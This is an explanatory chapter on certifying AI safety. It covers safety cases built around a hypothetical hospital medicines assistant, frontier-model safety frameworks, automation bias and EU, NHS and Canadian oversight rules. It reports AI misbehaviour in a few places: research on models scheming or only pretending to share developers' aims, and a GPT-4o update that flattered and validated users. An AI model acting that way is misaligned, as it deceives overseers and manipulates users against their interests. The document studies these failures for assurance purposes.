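In industries with more complicated machines, such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies used to show that a system was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how people began to question this approach after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the rules did not encourage companies to assess their own systems comprehensively.

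AI systems vary widely in how well they meet the four conditions. The table compares the medicines assistant with a hypothetical narrow system, a camera in the hospital pharmacy that identifies tablets before a machine packs them.

| Condition | Medicines assistant | Tablet camera |
|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | The supplier can replace the language model, and the hospital can change its instructions | One fixed model, one camera, constant lighting |
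| Known hazards | Patients can type anything, and each new search may find another kind of mistake | Wrong tablet, broken tablet, two tablets stuck together |
| Items tied to harm | No known formula links the supplier's training methods to the dose a patient reads | The test counts misidentified tablets, which are the harm itself |
| Service record | None yet | Thousands of tablets a day, which staff can check against the barcode on the original box |

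If the camera checks 3,000 tablets a day, it completes 300,000 checks in 100 days. If all of them are correct, that is enough to show an error rate below one in 100,000, without anyone having to read a transcript. A certificate could then justifiably cover the camera's safety in this pharmacy, as long as nobody changes the lighting or stocks a new tablet that looks like an old one.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) offers some support for treating narrow systems differently. When engineers build a system for a specific purpose, they can identify its hazards, quantify them and work out how dependable the system has to be. Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the AI inside it as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output. They are much more doubtful about products that are little more than a wrapper around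 a general language model. Training suppresses many of such a model's errors but leaves "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

A general system can still qualify for a certificate about a common harm. For example, if the system needlessly refused none of the 299 test questions, and those questions resembled what real patients ask, the pharmacists could certify a needless-refusal rate below one in 100 for the version they tested. The certificate would have to name the harm, because a reader might otherwise assume it covered doses too.

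### A safety case for the medicines assistant

Where a checklist is not enough, the main alternative is a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues divide into an objective, a scope, arguments and evidence. Its writer has to convince reviewers who start by assuming that the system is unsafe. This includes explaining why the evidence is enough, whereas a supplier can complete a checklist without explaining why its items matter.

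An argument is easier to make if the design helps. Suppose the supplier changes the assistant so that it no longer composes doses. When a patient asks about one, a fixed form collects the drug, the patient's age band, whether their kidneys work normally and whether they are pregnant. An ordinary program then shows a text that pharmacists have approved, or refers the patient to a pharmacist. Another ordinary program blocks any reply from the assistant that contains an amount or a frequency. A short safety case might look like this:

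| | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In the 12 months after launch, adult patients on the hospital's website get at most one dangerous dosing answer per 100,000 conversations | The four sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim 1 | Patients see amounts and frequencies only in approved texts | The program blocked all 600 doses that the assistant tried to write in testing |
| Sub-claim 2 | Each approved text is right for every patient who sees it | Pharmacists checked all 2,400 combinations of answers on the form |
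| Sub-claim 3 | Patients who need a pharmacist reach one in time | Referrals counted in the pharmacists' own queue, including at night |
| Sub-claim 4 | There is no other likely route to a dangerous dosing answer | A comparison of the hazard list with incident reports and helpline calls, plus open-ended searching |

Suppose one conversation in ten, or 20,000 a year, is about doses, and the assistant tries to write its own dose in one of every 100 of them. That makes 200 attempts a year. The program blocked all 600 attempts in testing, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at one in 200. At that rate, about one unapproved dose a year might get through, which is within the pharmacists' limit of two even if every such dose is dangerous.

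The evidence for sub-claim 2 is of a different kind. With 200 drugs, three age bands and two possible answers to each of the other two questions, the form has 200 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,400 combinations, which take 80 hours to check at two minutes each. The program always gives the same output for the same answers, so the pharmacists can check every case, which they could never do with a chatbot that accepts free text. But they have to assume patients know whether their kidneys work normally, and the safety case should state that assumption.

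The strongest objection is that a dosing answer can be dangerous without stating a dose. A patient who takes methotrexate might type, "Forgot Monday's tablet, can I just have one today and carry on tomorrow?" If the assistant answers "Yes, that's fine", the blocking program finds no amount and lets the reply through. If this happens once in 5,000 dosing conversations, there will be four dangerous answers a year, twice the limit. The claim would then be false, even though all the evidence for the first three sub-claims is sound.

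The pharmacists could test for such replies, but they would need about 60,000 clean dosing conversations to bring the upper bound down to one a year. It would probably take less work to change the design again and send every question about taking a medicine through the form. A scored review might have given the filter, the form and the referral system high marks without anyone noticing the gap. The safety case makes the gap easier to find because its author has to write down sub-claim 4, which a critic can then challenge.

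The whole case is also less certain than each sub-claim. If the pharmacists are 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, they may be only 80% sure that all four hold, because at worst the four 5% doubts add up. To be 95% sure of the whole case even then, they would need to be almost 99% sure of each sub-claim.

### How a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that fuel had probably reached a duct carrying very hot air. He traced the fire to design flaws introduced between about 1969 and 1989. The flaws were therefore already in the aircraft when the Ministry of Defence, its contractor and an independent adviser worked on its safety case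 from 2001 to 2005.

The people involved in the Nimrod safety case missed the danger because they already assumed the aircraft was safe after more than 30 years of flying, and so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When the contractor handed over its part of the work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The independent adviser had not read the contractor's reports. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the deaths.

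The Nimrod case should also make a reviewer more careful with the fourth condition for certifying by checklist. The aircraft had a long and genuine service record, but such a record is weak evidence about a fault that causes harm only in an unusual combination of circumstances. In this case, people seem to have stopped looking for faults because of the record.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

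Defenders of safety cases, such as Buhl and colleagues, reply that a case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and that an independent reviewer should read it before anyone decides. These safeguards are not a complete answer, because an author who wants a contract still has a reason to conclude that the system is safe, and the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser. Buhl and colleagues also report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but concede that there is little empirical evidence.

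Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers read the safety case alongside a separate risk case that argues against the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that risk cases were meant by their inventors to replace safety cases, and that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected them. This is a reason to keep the safety case, but a weak reason not to have somebody argue against the system as well. For the medicines assistant, a second group of pharmacists could spend a week trying to show that sub-claim 4 is false.

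### Safety cases for the most capable models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for their most capable models. Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on them takes the name from safety engineering but leaves out much of the method. The developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad enough to prevent it.

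Aircraft makers test their planes, but a plane is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of an accident. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers should start a safety case with the hazards, before anyone builds the system, and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Otherwise, it risks becoming "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. They also find gaps in the reasoning of published examples. One goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to connect the two.

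Their example covers two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer has to argue from what it did during training, at release and afterwards. For weapons, a developer might start by acknowledging that it cannot completely remove relevant information from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, add a further safeguard because that training is imperfect, and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

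This gives the argument a much better structure, but it does not settle how much risk the named person should accept. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method cut the rate of scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. The drop shows that the model improved, but whether 1% is tolerable depends on what a scheming model could do, which a test rate does not measure.

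British safety law applies a principle to such decisions: risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this principle could help even when the possible harm is so severe that it looks infinite. But a company that applied only this principle could accept a very large risk because reducing it further was too expensive. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI still lacks the established industry standards that other fields use to set their safety requirements.

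Buhl and colleagues set a numerical limit on risk in a sketch of a safety case, though they do not claim that the sketch would be good enough for a real system. The risk is unacceptable if the model's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The evidence consists of expert consultation, capability tests, a report by outside testers and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. No realistic number of tests could support such a low probability by counting failures, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the argument that the model is incapable of causing such an event. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that capability tests can miss abilities that a model has.

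Collman, Rogero and Brewer take this objection much further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about extinction from advanced AI, but the views in it are their own. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it.

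Collman and colleagues' central argument is that if a company plans to go ahead once it has dealt with the risks listed in its framework, it implies that all other risks are small enough to ignore. At the time, Anthropic's framework left out the risk from highly persuasive models because the company thought nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify leaving out a risk because it is small enough, but not because it is poorly understood.

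A hypothetical calculation shows how much a missed route to catastrophe could matter. Suppose a developer lists ten routes and reduces the probability of each to one in 10,000 a year, for a total of about one in 1,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the developer has missed an important route, which would have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe that year. That possibility adds one in 200, five times the total for the listed routes. Even if better safeguards eliminated all the listed risks, the overall risk would fall by only about a sixth.

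Collman and colleagues accept that any estimate of an unknown risk is a guess, but they want companies to publish their guesses so that others can challenge them. This seems right, although a made-up figure can look more scientific than it is, so a company that publishes "5%" should also publish its reasons. The review by Collman and colleagues covers documents from March 2025 or earlier, and some of its details may be out of date. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to its page on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

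Bloomfield and Rushby think existential risks from AI are remote and that attention to them is a distraction, while Collman and colleagues expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. But both groups think companies' tests and built-in protections fall far short of the assurance such a risk would require. Nobody can currently certify a frontier model as safe against catastrophe the way an inspector can certify a boiler.

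The objection is weaker for the hospital. A dangerous answer from the medicines assistant can kill a patient, but the number of patients limits the damage, and the hospital can switch the assistant off. The pharmacists can also learn from early mistakes, which a developer can't count on doing after a catastrophe.

### What a reviewer can write on the certificate

Most misleading certificates contain only true statements but leave out the limits, the evidence or what was assessed. The table gives some tempting phrases and more accurate replacements, again with invented details.

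| Instead of | The reviewer can write |
|---|---|
| "ISO/IEC 42001-certified medicines assistant" | "The supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. The certificate does not cover the assistant's answers." |
| "Independently audited for safety" | "An auditor concluded that the developer of the underlying model substantially complied with Illinois's framework requirements in 2028." |
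| "Passed, 31 out of 31" | "Release 4.2 met all 31 items of the hospital's checklist. We tested 22 items ourselves and took nine on the supplier's word." |
| "No dangerous answers in testing" | "We found no dangerous dosing answer in 520 test conversations. The rate could still be as high as 570 in 100,000. The hospital's limit is one in 100,000." |

A reviewer may write "safe enough" only after defining it and finding evidence that matches the definition. If the redesigned assistant survived the attack on sub-claim 4, the pharmacists could sign something like this:

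> We judge release 4.2 safe enough to answer adult patients' questions about doses on the hospital's website until 30 November 2027. Safe enough here means that we expect at most one dangerous dosing answer per 100,000 conversations. We rely on the attached safety case and assume that patients report their kidney function correctly. We did not assess answers about side effects. This certificate lapses if anyone changes the model, the form or the approved texts.

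The people who sign should have had the power to refuse. If they cannot truthfully fill in the rate, they can still issue the statement about the 31 checklist items, which may be useful to a buyer who knows what the items are. Somebody will probably copy only the first line of the statement onto a procurement slide, so the reviewers should write a line that is clear on its own: "Met all 31 checklist items; not shown to meet the hospital's safety limit."

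## Using qualified human judgement in sensitive deployments

The people who sign the hospital's certificate can refuse only if part of the decision is still theirs. Suppliers often promise "human oversight" without explaining what the human will do, and the phrase covers two jobs. Someone has to decide whether to release the assistant to patients, and someone may also check its individual answers once it is running.

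| | Deciding on release | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Once per version | Perhaps thousands of times a year |
| Time available | Days or weeks | A minute or two |
| What the person sees | Test results, hazard list, incident reports, safety case | One conversation |
| Common mistake | Letting a deadline or a good total settle the matter | Approving a bad answer because the last 500 were fine |

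Doing one of these jobs well does not make up for neglecting the other. A pharmacist who reads one conversation at a time may never notice that kidney patients get worse answers than everyone else. A release panel can notice this pattern, but it won't be present when a patient misspells methotrexate late at night. Microsoft used both kinds of judgement on facial recognition. It refused to support its use in traffic stops but allowed a trial in prisons if humans stayed in control.

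Both jobs require qualified human judgement, meaning a decision by someone with the relevant competence, access to the evidence, independence and the authority to refuse.

### What scoring leaves undecided

A score of 31 out of 31 shows that the assistant met every item on the checklist, but someone still has to decide whether those items suit this hospital. Suppose the hospital opens a dialysis unit. A well-written item on whether the assistant asks about kidney function works for most patients, but it can be the wrong item for people on dialysis, who often need different doses from other kidney patients.

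Someone also has to ask which hazards are missing from the checklist. For example, a ward pharmacist may know that many older patients have a son or daughter type their questions, and that the relative often doesn't know what other medicines the patient has at home.

Evidence can also conflict. Suppose the hospital's 520 test conversations contained no dangerous answers, but another hospital reports one in its first 8,000 conversations. An assistant ten times over the limit is about five times as likely to produce exactly one such answer as an assistant at the limit. The assistant at the limit is only 1.05 times as likely to produce none in the 520 tests, so the incident easily outweighs them. But this assumes that the incident is relevant, so a pharmacist has to find out whether the other hospital used the same release and instructions, and whether the answer would count as dangerous here.

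No test can determine how much risk is tolerable. The pharmacists chose a limit of two dangerous answers a year, but a sensible limit depends partly on what patients would do without the assistant. If the helpline closes at weekends and some patients guess their dose then, rejecting an assistant that gives three dangerous answers a year might do more harm than accepting it. Patients bear this risk, so some of them should help set the limit.

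Finally, the hospital has to decide, preferably before launch, when nobody is yet defending the assistant, what would make it switch the assistant off. One possible rule is to switch it off after two confirmed dangerous answers in one calendar month. An assistant whose rate of dangerous answers is exactly at the limit would trigger this rule about once in 80 months, while one that gives them ten times as often would trigger it about every other month. These figures assume that the hospital finds every dangerous answer. If it finds only half of them, the rule will take much longer to stop a bad assistant.

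### When the figures looked good and the testers were uneasy

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, when its test results were good but some of its testers had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on the standard tests, including tests of behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update.

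OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and it finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from the same period.

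Commenting on OpenAI's account in *2nd May 2025*, software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). This is fair, but the test results were also incomplete. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The A/B test was also a poor way to detect this fault, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The update's training had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. The test was therefore likely to give a good result whether the model had become more helpful or merely more flattering.

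We can estimate how much the testers' unease should have counted. Suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 15% of good ones, and that the figures alone make the company 90% sure an update is good. Unease then has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, which lowers the odds that the update is good from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of 69%. That is enough doubt to justify a week's delay, though hardly enough to abandon the update. The testers could have used the week to write 50 conversations in which a user describes a bad plan and wants approval, then compared how the old and new versions responded.

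OpenAI now says the launch was the wrong call and has changed its rules. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. It has promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It will also block launches because of qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

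The new rule seems sensible, but a single failure is weak evidence about how reliable testers are. OpenAI does not report how often its testers were also uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they are uneasy about half of all updates, their unease means little, and a company that blocked every launch they were uneasy about would also hold back many improvements.

### Why experts should not simply overrule the score

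Psychologists have long compared expert judgement with formulas, and the formulas have done well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Each study compared experts, who combined information in their heads ("clinical" prediction), with a formula or statistical rule ("mechanical" prediction). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others the two methods did about equally well, and the experts were clearly better in only a few.

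A likely explanation is that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time. An expert may give a vivid case too much weight, or weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next without noticing.

These findings are a serious objection to having an experienced pharmacist look at the scores and then decide by instinct, but they apply only partly here. The formulas in these studies predicted outcomes that researchers could check, often using data from many similar cases. Few organisations have enough past releases to fit a formula, and people usually choose a checklist's weights in a meeting. The resulting total score is consistent, but nobody knows whether it predicts harm.

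A formula also can't account for facts that nobody built into it. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started much of this research, gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can predict better than the formula. OpenAI's testers may have noticed a similarly important fact that a formula would miss. But experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many, and then they lose the advantage of having a formula.

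Structured professional judgement is an attempt at a compromise. Forensic psychiatrists use it to assess whether a patient is likely to become violent. The assessor writes down the evidence on each of a fixed list of risk factors, such as past violence and drug use, then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high without having to add up a score. The list keeps assessors from forgetting an important factor, and the final judgement lets them consider facts that are not on the list. But people seem to be worst at combining evidence, which the method still leaves to the assessor, so it does not fully address Grove and colleagues' findings.

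It may be better for the hospital to let reviewers use their judgement to refuse an assistant, but not to release one that has failed. The total and the minimum rules decide whether the assistant fails, and a qualified reviewer can still refuse it if it passes. Reviewers who think that a failure was a mistake can repair the item and test again with new questions. This keeps the consistency of the formula and still lets reviewers act on rare facts that the formula leaves out. It also means that the hospital will sometimes turn down or delay a good assistant, and patients who could have used it will have to wait or go without.

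### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

The evidence on checking individual answers is more worrying, since people often accept a machine's advice when they should not, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

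| Experience of the radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The AI product was simulated, so the size of the effect may be different in practice.

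Training does not remove the problem either. In the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

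Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice, but it had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether they would do better with no advice.

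Explanations from the AI may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI advising them had a systematic bias, and explanations in the form of images made no significant difference to that loss.

Warnings that point to a particular answer look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The warning can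 help only if the other models detect the mistake, and they may detect a planted error more easily than one that language models tend to share.

Other results are more favourable to AI advice. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of them. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision-making tasks. The hospital should therefore compare the assistant alone, the pharmacists alone and the two together before assuming that a human check improves results.

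In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen family doctors handled 260 simulated consultations, all based on difficult cases. The doctors could give up to three diagnoses for each consultation, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

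When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. The difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% may matter more to the hospital, because these doctors could not have been following the assistant. Some cases mislead doctors and AI alike, so a human check can fail to catch a mistake even without automation bias.

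Clinicians can also trust AI too little. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya ignored many beneficial recommendations from an AI tool and said, in a parallel study, that inappropriate responses had made them lose confidence in it. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the physicians were not routinely copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

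### How much a pharmacist's check is worth

Suppose the hospital keeps the original assistant, which writes its own dosing answers, and adds a program that flags suspicious ones. Flagged drafts wait until a pharmacist has read them, and the rest go straight to patients. The hospital would have to change the setting described in its claim, since staff now check some answers.

If the program flags 80% of dangerous drafts and pharmacists stop 90% of those, then out of every 100 dangerous drafts:

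- pharmacists stop 72;
- pharmacists approve eight by mistake;
- 20 go to patients without any pharmacist seeing them.

In total, 28% of dangerous drafts get through the human check. With a limit of two dangerous answers a year, the assistant can write 2 / 0.28, or about seven, dangerous drafts a year, which is one in 28,000 conversations. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this rate would take about 84,000 test conversations without a dangerous draft, compared with 300,000 if there were no human check.

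It still would not make the supplier's improved assistant acceptable. The assistant would write 20 dangerous drafts a year, and between five and six of them would reach patients. Even if the pharmacists never made a mistake, four would still reach patients because the program would not flag them. The table shows how the number of dangerous drafts the hospital can tolerate depends on both safeguards.

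| Dangerous drafts that the program flags | Flagged dangerous drafts that pharmacists stop | Dangerous drafts that reach patients | Dangerous drafts tolerable a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 38% | 5 |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 7 |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 10 |
| 95% | 90% | 14.5% | 14 |

In this example, better flagging helps more than perfect pharmacists would, so a hospital that spent its whole budget on training pharmacists would be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

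The 90% figure is not an unreasonable guess, judging by a study of pharmacists. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 American pharmacists compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. In each set of 100, 24 bottles contained the wrong drug. Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs. When an AI system correctly advised rejection, they rejected 91.8% or 96.1%, depending on how the system presented its advice. A flagged draft also comes with a warning.

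When the AI wrongly approved a drug, pharmacists who saw only its verdict on features such as colour and shape rejected the drug in 23 of 30 cases (76.7%). Those who also saw how certain the AI was rejected it in 25 of 30 (83.3%). Each group had 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw two such cases. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the uncertainty protected against bad advice, but a difference of two decisions is far too small to base the design of a product on.

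The hospital's pharmacists would have a harder job in one respect, because very few of the drafts they read would be dangerous. In the experiment, 22 of the AI's 38 recommendations to reject a drug were right. If the hospital's program flags 2% of conversations, the pharmacists will read 4,000 drafts a year, or about 11 a day. If there are seven dangerous drafts a year, about six would be among those 4,000, or one in 700. A pharmacist who has approved several hundred harmless drafts may start to approve them without reading closely.

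False alarms also reduce trust. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) measured trust after each decision in a similar task with 50 pharmacists. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug, trust fell most if the AI had waited for the pharmacist's decision before challenging it. The hospital can expect nearly all of its flags to be false alarms, so it should tell the pharmacists this in advance.

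The best way to find out whether pharmacists stop 90% of dangerous drafts is to plant some in their queue. The pharmacists should know that this happens but not which drafts are planted, and the software must withdraw the planted drafts before any patient sees them. If the pharmacists stop all of the first 30, the upper bound on their miss rate is about 10%. With one planted draft a week, this takes about seven months. The pharmacists also see dangerous drafts more often, which may help them stay alert.

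### What the rules require of the people in charge

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the EU AI Act's article on human oversight as of July 2026. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

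Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties take effect at the same time as the AI Act's other postponed high-risk rules.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust a system notice fewer of its failures. It also says that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The current text does mention automation bias by name, but the criticism that it does not seriously address the problem is stronger. The physicians in Pakistan had trained to evaluate AI output and still did worse with bad advice, so awareness alone is not much of a safeguard. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer has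 to catch.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both. If the second person accepts half of the false matches that the first one accepted, 5% get past both. The second person should therefore not see the first one's decision before making their own.

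The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so an organisation that uses the exception should at least measure how many false matches a single checker accepts.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) makes named clinicians responsible for part of this work. Two long-standing NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that use it, each require a clinical safety officer. The officer is a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management who oversees the list of hazards and the safety case. A medicines assistant would therefore have one officer at the supplier, who can learn how the system works, and another at the hospital, who knows its patients and incidents. Both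 officers are more likely to be competent than independent, because they work for organisations that probably want the product to go ahead.

Canada uses the score from its impact questionnaire to decide how much human judgement a government project needs. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must meet the requirements for their project's impact level, which depends partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. Projects at Levels II, III and IV need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. In 2023, the directive allowed a system to decide alone at Levels I and II but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

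The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that departments cannot avoid the directive by having an official sign each decision. Research on automation bias supports this rule, since the official may approve whatever the system recommends.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives unknown answers the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower impact level and therefore less human involvement. It would be safer to give an unknown risk the highest score until someone finds the answer.

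A title alone does not make a person qualified under any of these rules. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that a clinician who is present also needs the knowledge to judge the output, room to think, authority over the decision and a real opportunity to intervene. A pharmacist who has 30 seconds per flagged draft and can't see the patient's kidney results lacks two of these, even if she has a good degree. The list in Article 26 also leaves out independence, but the hospital should still not give the release decision to the manager who chose the supplier.

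### How the hospital can reach its decision

Each member of the release panel should first read the transcripts, the hazard list and the incident reports without seeing the total score, and write down a probability that the assistant is safe enough before any discussion. Otherwise a good total or a confident senior colleague may influence how everyone reads the transcripts. After seeing the score and hearing the others, members can revise their estimates, but the panel keeps both versions on file.

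The evidence for judging first is mixed. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. In another experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start. Those who made their own diagnosis first rarely changed it afterwards. Both experiments concerned single diagnoses, which are closer to checking answers than to deciding whether to release a system. If a release panel writes down its estimate before seeing the score, the hospital can at least find out later whether the experts knew anything that the score did not reflect.

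The panel should record its members' reasons, including dissenting ones, as well as their numbers. If four members are 95% sure that the assistant is safe enough and the fifth is only 40% sure, the average of 84% hides the disagreement. Perhaps the fifth noticed that the assistant gives in when a patient insists on a higher dose. The panel can ask her to describe a test that would change her mind, such as 50 conversations with insistent patients, and then run it before deciding, so that the other members have evidence to examine.

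At least one qualified member should have a veto over the release. If a hospital director can overrule the veto, he should have to give his reasons in writing, under his own name. The member should not lose money or status for using the veto, and the contract should allow the hospital to delay without paying a penalty. It also helps to check how often anyone has refused a release. If nobody has refused any of the last 30, all 30 may have been good, or people may not feel able to refuse.

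The hospital should then compare these judgements with what happened. A reviewer who was 90% sure that each of 20 releases was safe enough should be right in about 18 cases. If only 12 were safe enough, she is overconfident and the hospital should give her estimates less weight. At four releases a year, it takes five years to collect 20 results, so reviewers should also predict things that the hospital can check within a month, such as how many drafts the program will flag or how often the assistant will refer patients who ask about blood thinners.

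Vetoes are harder to check because no patient uses a rejected release. The pharmacists can keep a copy, though, and spend a day or two looking for the fault the reviewer feared. If they find it, they can add it to the list of hazards. If a reviewer has blocked six releases and the pharmacists have found nothing wrong with any of them, she is probably keeping useful versions from patients.

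## Reviewing again after changes and after the items become known

A correct decision to release the medicines assistant does not stay correct forever. The hospital signed a certificate for release 4.2, and the supplier will probably want to install release 4.3 within months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting AI systems and people change how they use them.

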